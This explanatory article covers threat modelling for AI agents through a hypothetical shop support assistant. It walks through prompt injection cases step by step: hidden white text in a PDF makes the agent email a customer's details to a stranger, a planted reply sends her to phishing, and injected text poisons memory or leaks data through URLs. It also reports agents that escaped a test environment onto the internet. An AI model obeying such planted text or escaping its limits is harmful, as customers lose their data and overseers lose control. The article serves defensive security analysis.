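# Which attack paths to list one by one and which to cover as a group in AI threat modelling

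## Attack paths, sinks and blast radius

Threat modelling means studying a system, usually before it goes into service, to find out how someone could attack or misuse it and what its makers should do about that. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by fifteen practitioners, defines it as analysing "representations of a system" for security and privacy concerns. The representation is often a data flow diagram, in which boxes stand for the parts of the system and arrows for the data that moves between them. In threat modelling, a threat is an action that can cause harm. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* gives the example of an interface that lets anyone connect and run commands without logging in.

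Engineers have studied ordinary software in this way for more than 25 years, but AI agents are newer and harder to study. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by choosing and calling tools, which are functions such as sending an email or querying a database. An attacker who gets text in front of the model may be able to steer those calls. There are many routes from the text to the calls, so analysts have to decide which to examine one at a time and which to cover together with a single safeguard.

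### The four questions

Most current threat modelling follows four questions that Adam Shostack, who led the design of a threat modelling tool at Microsoft, worked out between 2006 and 2014. In the manifesto's wording they are:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good enough job?

Shostack (2024) defends the exact wording of the framework's questions in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. "Working on" limits a team to the part of the system it is changing now, whereas "building" would include the whole product. People who know no security jargon can answer "What can go wrong?" The third question uses "do" rather than "fix" because a team can also remove a risk by redesign, accept it, or pass it to someone else.

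Shostack words the last question as "Did we do a good job?" The manifesto's working group, which included him, added "enough" after "good". He thinks the change can help organisations that are just starting, but he also points out that "good enough" is hard to assess. This difficulty arises immediately with agents, because no team can list every path through one, so "enough" has to mean less than every path.

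### The support assistant

The support assistant is a hypothetical agent that answers an online shop's customers. The setting resembles one in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), where a support worker can give refunds and gift cards to customers who may be lying.

A source is a place where an attacker can get text or data into the system. The support assistant's sources are the customer's message, any file the customer attaches, and any web page the assistant opens. The shop writes its own help pages and order records, so those count as trusted in this example.

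A sink is a point where the system's output takes effect, such as a tool call or a displayed reply. The support assistant has seven, one for each of its six tools and one for the reply on the customer's screen.

| Sink | Normal use | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order | Find a customer's purchase | Bring a name, address and purchases into the conversation |
| Read help page | Fetch one of the shop's own articles | Very little |
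| Open web page | Check a courier's or manufacturer's site | Send data out inside the requested address, or bring in more hostile text |
| Send email | Confirm a return | Send a customer's details to a stranger |
| Issue refund | Pay a customer back | Take money the shop does not owe |
| Write to memory | Keep a preference for later conversations | Plant a false fact that resurfaces later |
| Displayed reply | Answer the customer | Mislead the customer |

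When a tool opens a web page, the request is a sink, because the model's output decides which address the tool contacts, and the page that comes back is a source.

### Prompt injection

The main risk here is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes an early demonstration by Riley Goodside, who asked the language model GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the directions above and translate it as "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 output exactly those words.

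Goodside was both the user and the attacker, so he harmed nobody. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed how a third party could do the same to someone else. They named the attack indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants text where the model is likely to read it later, on a web page or in an email, and never talks to the model directly. They found that instructions on a web page worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat even when human readers couldn't see them. The third party need not be a criminal. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts seeking local data and operating instructions as part of its measures against abuse, and has said it will stop.

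The weakness arises because the shop's instructions, the customer's question and the attachment all reach the language model as one run of text, and the model predicts what comes next from the whole of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the typed text as a command. David C sees no equivalent for language models, which have no inherent division between data and instructions, and he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Shostack (2026) calls the problem "currently unsolvable" in *PHANTOM-B*, a guide to threats from language models.

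Developers can still make successful attacks rarer. OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, according to *Understanding prompt injections*, and the company reports that most of the data-stealing attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. OpenAI is describing its own product and only the attacks it has noticed, so a public competition gives a better idea of the odds. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3 per cent. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 per cent, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 per cent. Both are 2025 models, and later ones may do better. But if the 0.5 per cent rate carried over, an attacker who sent the shop a thousand doctored attachments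 could expect about five to work.

An analyst therefore has to assume that some injections will succeed, and so can't fully trust anything the agent does afterwards. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* treats every action downstream of untrusted data as potentially under the attacker's control. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security firm NCC Group, recommends treating the language model itself as a potential attacker and denying it anything one would deny an attacker. In the support assistant, once the model has read a customer's attachment, a refund later in the same conversation is suspect, even if the visible part of the attachment has nothing to do with money.

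### Two paths from one attachment

An attack path is a sequence of steps from a source to a sink. Suppose an attacker sets up a fake warranty site. A customer with a broken kettle downloads a PDF form from it, attaches the form to her message and asks the support assistant whether the warranty covers her. The form contains a paragraph in white type on a white background.

1. A program extracts the text of the PDF, hidden paragraph included, and adds it to what the model reads.
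2. According to the hidden paragraph, every warranty claim needs registration, and the assistant should email the customer's name, address and order details to the "registry".
3. The model calls the order tool, which returns those details.
4. The model calls the email tool, taking the recipient from the PDF and the message from the order record.

A stranger now knows where the customer lives and what she buys. Each tool call is normal on its own, because the shop wanted the assistant to read attachments, look up orders and send emails, and the customer was entitled to see her own order. The harm comes from the sequence of calls and from who chose the email's recipient.

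Greshake and colleagues anticipated this pattern in 2023. In their example, a personal assistant reads an email containing instructions, accesses personal data and sends it on. The same thing later happened to a commercial product, when a 2025 vulnerability called EchoLeak let a single email make Microsoft Copilot leak files, according to lecture slides from UT Austin.

The hidden text need not look like an attack. OpenAI has published an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like a dull message about a company restructuring. It lists extracting an employee's name and address among other chores, and says the reader's assistant "has full authorization" to proceed. The email worked half the time in testing, though with only one user request. Shostack imagines an expense claim that includes a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve out-of-policy spending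 than to argue. A guard that looks for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would miss both.

In a variant of this attack, only the hidden paragraph in the PDF is different. It now contains an instruction to reply that the warranty is valid and that the customer must confirm her card number on the fake site within 24 hours. The model writes this reply without calling any tool, and the path ends when the shop's own page displays it.

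Any harm depends on what the customer does. Greshake and colleagues expected people to fall for this kind of attack because they might trust an assistant's answer where they would distrust a phishing email. This prediction is plausible, but they did not measure whether users behave this way.

The misleading reply is non-action output, meaning output designed only to be displayed, without triggering a tool call or change of state. Displayed text sometimes triggers one anyway.

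### How far the damage spreads

The emailed order and the misleading reply start from the same source but differ in blast radius, which is the harm an attacker could do by controlling a given sink. David C suggests estimating a tool's blast radius by imagining that the attacker has direct access to it. With the help-page tool, the attacker could read articles that the shop already publishes, but with the refund tool he could drain the shop's account, unless ordinary code outside the model capped refunds at, say, £50 per customer. Employers impose such limits on human support staff because somebody will eventually fool them, and OpenAI favours limits on agents for the same reason.

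According to Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, threat modelling for AI should aim to limit the blast radius rather than enforce perfect behaviour. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* says that tools, memory and additional agents all enlarge the blast radius. Memory does so partly by letting an injection outlast the session, whereas an ordinary injection ends with it. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security firm Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page planted a fake travel provider in an assistant's long-term memory. When a user later asked for travel advice, the assistant recommended the fake provider.

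Blast radius depends mostly on the sink, but the route makes some difference. An attacker who reaches the refund tool through a web page can take as much money as one who reaches it through an attachment. The route still matters even when the tool is protected, because the email tool, for example, can leak far more after the model has looked up an order than when it has read only the customer's greeting.

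Protecting the tool once is an example of a class-level control, a single safeguard meant to cover every path in a group, including paths nobody has listed. The shop could require staff to approve any email to an address that is not on the customer's account. An attentive reviewer would then catch the warranty email, as well as emails that originated from a web page the analyst never considered. For displayed replies, the shop could remove every link to an outside site.

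The alternative is to itemise a path, analysing it separately and assigning it its own controls. This takes time, but an analyst who followed the warranty path step by step might ask why the extraction program passes on text that no human can see, or why the order tool returns a home address when the question is about a kettle. An approval rule on emails would leave both faults in place, and they might matter on other paths too.

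### Which paths get separate study

Three sources and seven sinks make 21 pairs, and there are many more paths if the analyst counts those that detour through several tools. If the shop's analyst has two days, she cannot list every path individually, and she has to choose which ones to list before she knows what she would find by examining them more closely.

Practitioners' advice suggests three ways to choose which attack paths to list one by one. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Focus on high priority threats(?)* argues for searching the system methodically first and ranking the threats only when deciding what to do about them. Microsoft recommends starting from the worst outcomes, so that the severity of a harm sets its priority and its likelihood shapes the response. The third way is to list each path that reaches a sensitive tool and cover the rest, chiefly those that end in displayed text,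 with one control for the whole group. This relies on NVIDIA's observation that, without a sensitive tool, the primary risk from a manipulated model is misinformation.

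## Why a complete list of attack paths is out of reach

An analyst can list every attack path for some AI systems, depending on how much the model controls while the system is running. In February 2025, NVIDIA published a scale for this with four levels of autonomy, from 0 to 3. A developer could build the support assistant at any of these levels.

### From a single answer to a free loop

At level 0, each customer question leads to one call to one model, which answers without tools. The only path runs from the question to the displayed reply.

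At level 1, the system makes several calls in an order the developer fixed beforehand. Suppose the assistant always summarises the attachment, then looks up the order, then emails the customer a confirmation. Because every run follows the same steps, the analyst can draw the whole flow on one page and see that the email goes out after the model has read an untrusted file. NVIDIA says that reordering the steps is often enough at this level. The shop could send the confirmation before the assistant opens the attachment.

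In a level 2 system, the model picks a branch at each decision point the developer chose. The assistant might sort each message into refunds, deliveries or warranties and follow a fixed routine for each. Nobody knows in advance which branch a run will take, but the diagram has no loops, so the list of paths is finite. The analyst can go through it and study the branches where untrusted text reaches a sensitive tool. This works only while there are few decision points, because ten in a row with three options at each would give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths.

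At level 3 the model can call any tool at any time, change its plan, and decide when to stop. The support assistant with its six tools is a system of this kind. The result of each call goes back to the model, which chooses again, so the diagram contains a loop. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a conference talk on attacking agents, describes a coding agent in such a loop that tried to install a library under the name "bad_pands" and got an error. The agent guessed that the name should have been "bad_panda" and tried again. A designer could hardly have included that second attempt in a diagram drawn beforehand.

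The loop also makes it harder to predict where an attacker's text can go. At levels 1 and 2, the analyst can mark every step after the attachment and treat the rest as clean. At level 3, any tool may run after the attachment. NVIDIA calls the general problem of tracing untrusted data "almost intractable".

NVIDIA states that the scale measures how hard a system is to predict, and it assesses the tools separately, so a higher level does not in itself mean more danger. A level 3 assistant has endless paths, but it can do little harm on any of them if its only tool reads help pages. A level 1 program that refunds whatever sum it finds in an attachment could empty the shop's account, even though it has only one path.

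### Counting the support assistant's paths

Suppose a path consists of one source followed by a sequence of tool calls. There are three sources, and at each call the model can choose any of six tools, including one it has already used. That makes 3 × 6 paths with one call, 3 × 6² with two, and 3 × 6ⁿ with n. For sequences of up to five calls, the analyst adds these up:

3 × (6 + 6² + 6³ + 6⁴ + 6⁵) = 3 × (6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 + 7,776) = 27,990

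For up to eight calls, three more powers join the sum:

3 × (6 + 6² + … + 6⁸) = 3 × 2,015,538 = 6,046,614

The longest sequences make up most of either total. Of the 27,990 paths, 23,328 have exactly five calls, and each further call the shop allows multiplies the total by about six. If the analyst spent all sixteen working hours of her two days on the paths, she would have two seconds for each path of up to five calls, or a hundredth of a second for each path of up to eight.

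These figures are crude. They include many sequences that no attacker would want, such as reading the same help page five times. They also leave out paths that end in the displayed reply, and including those would roughly double the totals. Every use of the email tool counts as the same step, regardless of recipient or content. A better count would still multiply with every extra call. The shop can make the list finite by stopping the assistant after five calls, but it would still have 27,990 paths to read.

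### How network security dealt with the same growth

Engineers who defend computer networks faced this problem in the 1990s. An attacker rarely stops at the first machine. He might break into a company's web server, use it to change files on a file server, and wait for someone at a workstation to run one of them. An attack graph is a diagram of all such chains. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler) described an early tool that could build these graphs and find the paths most likely to succeed or cheapest for the attacker.

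In the early graphs, each node stood for the state of the entire network, meaning everything the attacker had gained so far. This made the graphs enormous. *FASHION* (Callahan, Curry and colleagues, 2020) notes that if an attacker might or might not have each of k capabilities, there are 2ᵏ possible states. For the support assistant, a state could be the set of tools the model has called so far. Six tools give 2⁶, or 64, sets, which is manageable, but twenty give more than a million.

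Computer scientists call this state explosion, and it soon makes a complete list impractical for software as well as people. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, tried an existing tool on a network of only ten machines with five vulnerabilities each. The tool took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges, the arrows between states. Faster computers can handle larger graphs, but there is still a limit. Li and Hale (2025), in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, modelled 150 computers, a fifth of them vulnerable, and produced a graph with 5,859,375 states and 56,640,625 edges that took up 13.5 gigabytes.

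Some of the paths in a state graph are duplicates. If an attacker needs to do two unrelated things, the graph contains one path for each order. Removing the duplicates helps, but Ou and colleagues point out that the graph can still be exponentially large, so researchers needed a different kind of graph.

In *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002), Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik proposed an attack graph based on an assumption they call monotonicity. Nothing the attacker does takes away his ability to do something else, so he never has to backtrack. Once he has a password, for example, he keeps it. The order in which he gained things then no longer matters, and the graph needs only one node for each fact, such as "the attacker can run programs on the file server", instead of one for each combination of facts. They compared their method with a published test on five machines,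 where the state graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges, and found that theirs would need at most 229 nodes.

The search works in rounds, and the warranty attack shows how. At the start, the attacker's hidden paragraph is in the attachment.

1. The model reads the attachment and follows the paragraph, so the attacker can now steer tool calls.
2. Because he can steer calls, he can have the model look up the order, which brings the customer's address into the conversation. He can also have it write to memory or issue a refund.
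3. Because he can steer calls and the address is in the conversation, he can have it emailed to a stranger.

Each round adds every fact that the existing facts make possible, and the search stops when a round adds nothing new. Looking up the same order again adds no new facts, so the search ignores the thousands of sequences that differ only in such repeats. With A facts and E possible attack steps, there can be at most A rounds of at most about A × E checks each, so the total work is at most about A² × E. This growth is polynomial, so doubling the size of the problem multiplies the work by a fixed number instead of squaring it or worse.

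The monotonicity assumption is not strictly true. Ammann and colleagues discuss an attack that relays traffic through a machine in the middle and occupies a port that a second attack needs. They answer that a clever attacker could switch back and forth between the two attacks. They also leave out attackers who are caught partway through. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis*, which proposes a rival method, argues that monotonic models cannot represent real-world situations. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2016) calls the assumption reasonable in most cases, though not always applicable.

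It would also be wrong in places for the support assistant. If ordinary code caps refunds at £50 per customer, the first refund uses up the allowance and the attacker loses an ability. But this error makes the attacker look stronger than he is, so it may lead the analysis to include attacks that would fail, but not to omit one that would work. Defenders usually prefer to err in that direction. Lynch and Harang give agent developers a rule with the same effect, "Once tainted, always untrusted", so the shop doesn't have to work out whether the attacker's influence has worn off.

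### A small graph with millions of paths

A small graph can contain millions of paths. The support assistant's whole diagram fits on a page, with three boxes for the sources, six for the tools, one for the displayed reply, and 63 arrows showing what can follow what. It contains 6,046,614 paths of up to eight calls. Ou and colleagues ran into the same problem in practice when an earlier version of their software, which wrote out attack paths one by one, blew up exponentially on a real network of 20 machines. Their new version built the graph without writing out the paths, and it handled 1,000 fully connected machines on an ordinary desktop computer of the time.

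Many useful questions can be answered from the graph without listing paths. To find out whether text in an attachment can reach the email tool, a program starts at the attachment and follows the arrows, visiting each box once. Ammann and colleagues search backwards from the attacker's goal to find the steps that contribute to it. In their worked example with three machines, only eight of 30 possible steps did. A program can also look for a set of steps whose removal would cut the attacker off from the goal. Such a set may be more useful than a list of paths to someone choosing controls.

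Risk is harder to measure without a list of attack paths. Callahan and colleagues, whose software reconfigures company networks to make them safer, use two shortcuts. One adds up the value of everything the attacker can reach. The other finds the path with the highest combination of likelihood and impact. A path's likelihood is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the program can add up steps as a route planner adds up distances to find the shortest road.

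Adding up everything within reach treats unlikely outcomes as certain. Searching for the riskiest path counts only the harm at the end of that path, and it may choose a path that would fail because one of its steps also needs something the path doesn't provide. In the warranty attack, for example, the email is harmful only if the order record is already in the conversation.

Muñoz-González and colleagues estimate the chance that an attacker reaches each node, using a method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes. On artificial networks, its typical error was below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that approximate answers are good enough because analysts use them to set priorities and the input probabilities are themselves rough estimates. This argument is stronger for agents, where there is less data on how often each step succeeds.

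### Listing pairs instead of sequences

Researchers are adapting attack graphs to agents, but most teams simply pair each source with each sink and ignore what happens in between. For the support assistant, these are the 21 pairs already counted, and in two days the analyst could spend about 45 minutes on each. Lynch and Harang similarly ask developers which inputs an attacker can control and what the system invokes after the model has processed them.

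The table shows how each type of list grows if the shop doubles its number of tools. "Sets of tools" means the analyst notes which tools a path uses and ignores their order and any repetition.

| What the analyst lists | 6 tools | 12 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences of up to 8 calls | 6,046,614 | 1,407,212,820 |
| Sequences of up to 5 calls | 27,990 | 814,356 |
| Sets of tools, for each source | 189 | 12,285 |
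| Pairs of source and sink | 21 | 39 |

Listing pairs works better for a looping agent than for an office network, where many machines can't reach each other and much of the work is finding out which can. In the support assistant, any text the model has read may influence any call it makes later, so all 21 pairs are connected unless code outside the model blocks them. The analyst can assume the connection and spend her 45 minutes on what an attacker would gain from it.

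The drawback of listing pairs is that a pair doesn't record the order of the steps. Suppose an instruction injected through an attachment makes the assistant look up an order and then open a web page. The model can put the customer's address in the URL it requests, which sends the address to whoever runs the site. If the assistant opens the page first, that request carries no order data because the model hasn't looked up the order yet. A list of pairs covers both cases with the single entry "attachment to web page".

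Pairs also leave out the data the agent gathers along the way. The warranty attack shares the entry "attachment to email" with an attack that leaks only the customer's greeting, and an analyst thinking of the greeting would rate the pair as minor. She can correct for this by assuming, for every pair, that the agent has already fetched everything its tools can fetch. As before, this monotonicity assumption overstates the danger in some cases. It also gives her no reason to examine the intermediate steps, several of which may look harmless but add up to a serious attack.

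Other compact methods also lose some of the order of an attacker's steps. An attack tree breaks the attacker's goal into smaller goals until it reaches simple actions. Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2021), in *A Novel Approach for Attack Tree to Attack Graph Transformation*, praise such trees for describing complex threats concisely, but add that a tree doesn't clearly show a possible plan for a successful attack. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, survey more than 30 methods based on diagrams without loops, some of which let the analyst mark actions that must happen in sequence. The shop's analyst could do the same for a few pairs, for example by writing "after an order lookup" next to "attachment to email", and leave the other entries as they are.

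### What language models add

The difficulty so far comes from combining tools, and any program that called six tools in a free loop would have it. Language models make it worse, partly because their inputs and outputs are free-form text. An ordinary attack graph consists of facts that a scanner can check, such as which version of a program a server runs. Ou and colleagues require every condition to be a combination of true or false statements about how the network is configured. "The model will obey this paragraph" does not fit that format, because whether the model obeys depends on the wording, and an attacker can always try another wording. An attacker can also hide the paragraph more thoroughly than by setting it in white type. Lynch and Harang used invisible characters to put instructions into a coding agent's rules file that appeared to contain only "Please only write secure code".

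The same text may also have different effects on different runs. OpenAI's published example, an email about a company restructuring, worked about half the time, so the path existed only on some runs. Network analysts can assign a probability to each step, but Muñoz-González and colleagues assume that the chance of success is the same for every attacker and stays nearly constant over time. Neither assumption suits a language model well, because a patient attacker can test many versions of a text, and the shop may switch to a new model next month. For these reasons, one test in which the assistant ignored a hostile attachment is weak evidence that the path is closed.

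A model may also find a route that is missing from the diagram. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* cites reports from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute described agents going beyond their intended limits. In one case, the agents found an unexpected way out of a test environment onto the open internet. These agents were working on long tasks with reduced safeguards, so the reports are little guide to how often a shop's assistant would do the same, but they show that a count based on six tools can be too low. For example, opening a web page is one tool in the shop's diagram, but on a badly designed site, just opening an address can cancel a booking or confirm a payment.

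With memory, a path can continue from one conversation into the next. Lynch and Harang's diagram of an agent's inputs and outputs, which they label incomplete, shows memory as both. In the support assistant, writing a note to memory is a sink. When the assistant reads the note back a week later, the note is a source, and adding it to the analyst's list gives her 4 × 7 = 28 source-sink pairs. A limit of five calls per conversation therefore doesn't limit the length of a path.

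Delegation to other agents also appears on both sides of that diagram. Suppose the shop lets the support assistant pass difficult cases to a second agent that handles payments to suppliers. The assistant's diagram shows this agent as one more tool, but one call to it can trigger any path through the second agent, which has its own tools and perhaps its own memory. NVIDIA warns that when agents delegate, share memory and call one another, one mistake can quickly spread to the rest. The analyst can still enter the hand-off as a sink, as long as its blast radius includes everything the second agent can do.

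## The case for searching systematically before ranking

On Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack warns against listing only the dangerous attack paths, the obvious shortcut when an analyst can't list them all. He recalls that "We need to focus on high priority threats!" was practically a refrain at a National Academies meeting on securing AI systems. He accepts the need for speed but calls the advice worrisome and quite possibly dangerous.

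Without a systematic search, a team may prioritise the threats that come to mind first. At the shop, these would probably be fraudulent refunds, since everyone can picture money leaving the account. The team may then stop searching once it has a few threats that look serious, or enough to use up its budget for fixes, and never consider the assistant's memory. It may also misjudge a threat it has barely examined, such as a leak through the address of a web page the assistant opens. Shostack adds that teams never return to the threats they ignored.

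Leaving a threat off the list this early is hard to correct, whereas someone can later move up a threat that was ranked too low, for example when the shop raises its limit on refunds. Shostack would therefore keep "What can go wrong?" separate from "What are we going to do about it?" and leave ranking to the second question.

He also asks whose interests a ranking serves. Much academic work on language model security is about model theft, which matters a great deal to the companies that build models. It may matter less to other people than a model that helps someone plan a mass shooting. The shop could show the same bias by ranking refunds first because it bears that loss itself, while a leaked address mainly harms the customer.

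### Going through the diagram with STRIDE

An analyst can search systematically without listing paths, by asking the same questions about each part of the data flow diagram. STRIDE, a method developed at Microsoft, supplies the questions. The name comes from the initials of six types of threat:

- **Spoofing:** posing as another person or program
- **Tampering:** changing data or programs without permission
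- **Repudiation:** being able to deny having done something
- **Information disclosure:** obtaining private data
- **Denial of service:** making the system unavailable to its users
- **Elevation of privilege:** gaining powers one isn't supposed to have

Some types of threat apply only to certain parts of a system. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, describes a version in which the analyst checks people and outside systems for spoofing and repudiation; data stores and data flows for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service; and running programs for all six types. The support assistant's email tool is a program and its memory is a data store, so the analyst asks six questions about the tool and three about the memory, nine in all.

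| Threat type | Email tool | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A fraudster's message reaches customers from the shop's real address | |
| Tampering | Hidden text in an attachment changes who receives a return confirmation | Hidden text plants a false note, such as a wrong returns address |
| Repudiation | The log shows that the assistant sent an email, but not whose text prompted it | |
| Information disclosure | The assistant emails a customer's order details to a stranger | A note about one customer turns up in another's conversation |
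| Denial of service | The assistant sends so many emails that mail providers block the shop | Junk notes crowd out the useful ones |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone who could only write to the shop can now write to anyone in its name | |

The warranty attack appears under information disclosure, although the analyst hasn't traced the path that leads to it. She also finds entries that someone looking only for serious attacks would probably miss, such as the inadequate log. A better log wouldn't have stopped the warranty email, but without one the shop can't tell afterwards whether the request came from the customer or the PDF.

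The number of questions depends on the number of parts, however many calls the assistant makes. A simple diagram of the support assistant has seven programs (the model and six tools) and three data stores (orders, help pages and memory). It also has four outside parties (customers, outside websites, email recipients and the payment provider) and 14 connections. The total is

7 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 4 × 2 + 14 × 3 = 101

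questions, or about nine and a half minutes each over the analyst's two days. An extra tool would add six questions for the program and three for its connection to the model, plus a few for anything else it connects to.

Shostack prefers this kind of search to attack trees used alone, because a tree records an analysis but doesn't prompt anyone to look for another way to reach the same goal. But he concedes that STRIDE is very general and may be no better than brainstorming at finding threats specific to language models. The question about tampering, for example, makes the analyst think about altered input, but she must already know that a PDF can contain white text on a white background. Shostack expects more specific results from the Berryville Institute's risk analysis of language models. STRIDE also takes the parts one at a time, so the table doesn't show that the email tool becomes more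 dangerous after an order lookup.

### Connecting the steps with ATAG

Software can work out such connections. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, describe a program that builds attack graphs for applications in which several agents work together. It extends MulVAL, a program for analysing networks that Ou helped to write. The user describes the application as a set of facts, such as which agent receives the user's request, which agents pass data to each other, and which language model each one uses. ATAG adds facts about the known weaknesses of those models, and its rules determine what an attacker can do next. For one type of attack, the main rules are roughly these:

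1. An agent is open to prompt injection if it receives the user's request, doesn't check its input, and uses a model with a known weakness to malicious links.
2. The next agent is open to "excessive agency", meaning that it does more than its job requires, if it can reach the internet and its model has a suitable known weakness.
3. The agent that writes the final answer can then misinform the user, if its model has a known weakness to doctored web content.

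ATAG applies the rules to build the graph, then traces each path from a starting point to a final goal. It ranks the paths by risk only after this search, as Shostack recommends. A path's score is the product of the risk scores along it, which ATAG bases on how often each attack succeeded in published tests.

The program also scores each agent by multiplying the success rate of attacks on it by its number of connections, which stands in for the damage an attacker could do. The number of connections is a poor measure of that damage. An agent that paid refunds and talked to only one other agent would get a low score, even if it could empty the shop's account.

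Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on two applications, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. One was a trip planner in which three agents work in sequence to choose a city, research it and write an itinerary. The attacker added an instruction to the travel request, telling the planner to prioritise a particular blog. Invisible text on the blog recommended the attacker's chosen place, and the itinerary included it. ATAG's graph of this attack had three steps, matching the rules above.

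In the other application, one agent coordinated four others that fetched, categorised, prioritised and answered emails. The attacker's first email threatened the categorising agent with termination and told it to include its own instructions in its output, which the answering agent then sent back to the attacker. The attacker's next email, marked urgent, asked the application to search the mailbox for recent messages with subjects like "Sensitive" or "Confidential". The reply listed each message's sender, subject and opening. ATAG's graph connected six weaknesses across four of the five agents.

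Gandhi and colleagues report that ATAG captured every attack they demonstrated, but they had written its rules for those same attacks. The tests therefore show that ATAG can represent such attacks, which can help a team see how the attacks fit together. The tests provide little evidence that ATAG would find an attack its makers hadn't thought of.

ATAG also depends on its catalogue of known weaknesses, which contained 44 records covering 37 versions of language models. The researchers compiled it from three papers and their own attacks. If the catalogue has no suitable entry for the shop's model, the rules don't apply and the graph shows no path, even though an attack might work. An input check also removes the path, because the prompt injection rule applies only when there is no such check. Attackers can often get past these checks, so a graph with no paths could give the shop false confidence.

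A larger catalogue would help, but published attacks cover some areas much better than others. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had tested attacks and released their materials. Most of these attacks targeted prompts, memory or tools in a single agent, and fewer dealt with complex groups of agents or harm that builds up over a long time. They don't claim that the same gaps exist in all research, but the shortage of tests on groups of agents matters for ATAG, which is meant for those systems.

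### How many threats a search misses

A person going through a diagram can notice threats that no catalogue contains, but also overlooks a lot. Over two years, Scandariato and colleagues measured how much by having ten teams of master's students (41 people) apply STRIDE to a digital publishing system for newspapers. The students had training, a catalogue of concrete threats to check against, and about ten days to finish after a four-hour lab session. Two experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system and assessed the teams' reports.

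An average team found 21.1 correct threats, reported 4.9 incorrect ones and overlooked 38.7. The researchers calculated two ratios for each team:

- precision = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect), with an average of 0.81
- recall = correct ÷ (correct + overlooked), with an average of 0.36

Most of the threats the teams reported were correct, but they missed almost two-thirds of those they could have found. The number missed ranged from two to 52, and the team that missed only two also reported the most incorrect threats, 15. Teams that spent longer did not find more correct threats. In the third year, another 16 students analysed a version of the system with login and access controls, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31.

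These results count against Shostack's claim that a structured search lets a team be confident it has found the high-priority threats. The students rated the steps easy or of normal difficulty, and they didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. Professionals may do better, and the experts counted all threats equally, so the missed ones may have been minor. The study had no group that worked without STRIDE, so it can't show whether brainstorming would have found more or fewer threats.

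The third year provides some evidence for searching systematically. Students that year had to write requirements for login and access before they used STRIDE. All four teams ignored login, assuming the system had one. After the STRIDE analysis, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, session timeouts, and monitoring of suspicious login attempts. Part of the improvement may have come from returning to the same system.

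### How consistently people rate severity

Any list still needs ranking, and Shostack wants researchers to test whether different people rank threats alike and whether one person does so over time. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tested this for the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines eight judgements about a software flaw into a severity score from 0 to 10. They surveyed 196 CVSS users. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68 per cent of those 59 gave different severity ratings from their first.

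The 196 people in the survey were inconsistent in judging, among other things, whether a flaw in one component affects others. An analyst makes the same judgement when she asks how far an injection could spread through an agent. The survey used common types of flaws in ordinary software, each with a written description, so threats to a system that isn't yet in service are probably at least as hard to rate.

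*Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026) tested, with 389 people recruited online, whether software that highlighted keywords could help them score flaws. It helped with certain types of flaw and could make people more confident, but it did not consistently make them more accurate.

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead, a grid with likelihood on one side and harm on the other. Anthony Cox showed that such grids can do worse than ranking at random, as *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recounts. Suppose the shop counts likelihood as high from 50 per cent and harm as high from £5,000. It rates a threat "high" if both are high, "low" if neither is, and "medium" otherwise. The figures below are invented.

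| Threat | Likelihood | Harm | Rating | Likelihood × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading replies about returns | 65% | £1,000 | Medium | £650 |
| Fraudulent refunds | 35% | £4,000 | Low | £1,400 |
| Leaked customer details | 5% | £7,000 | Medium | £350 |

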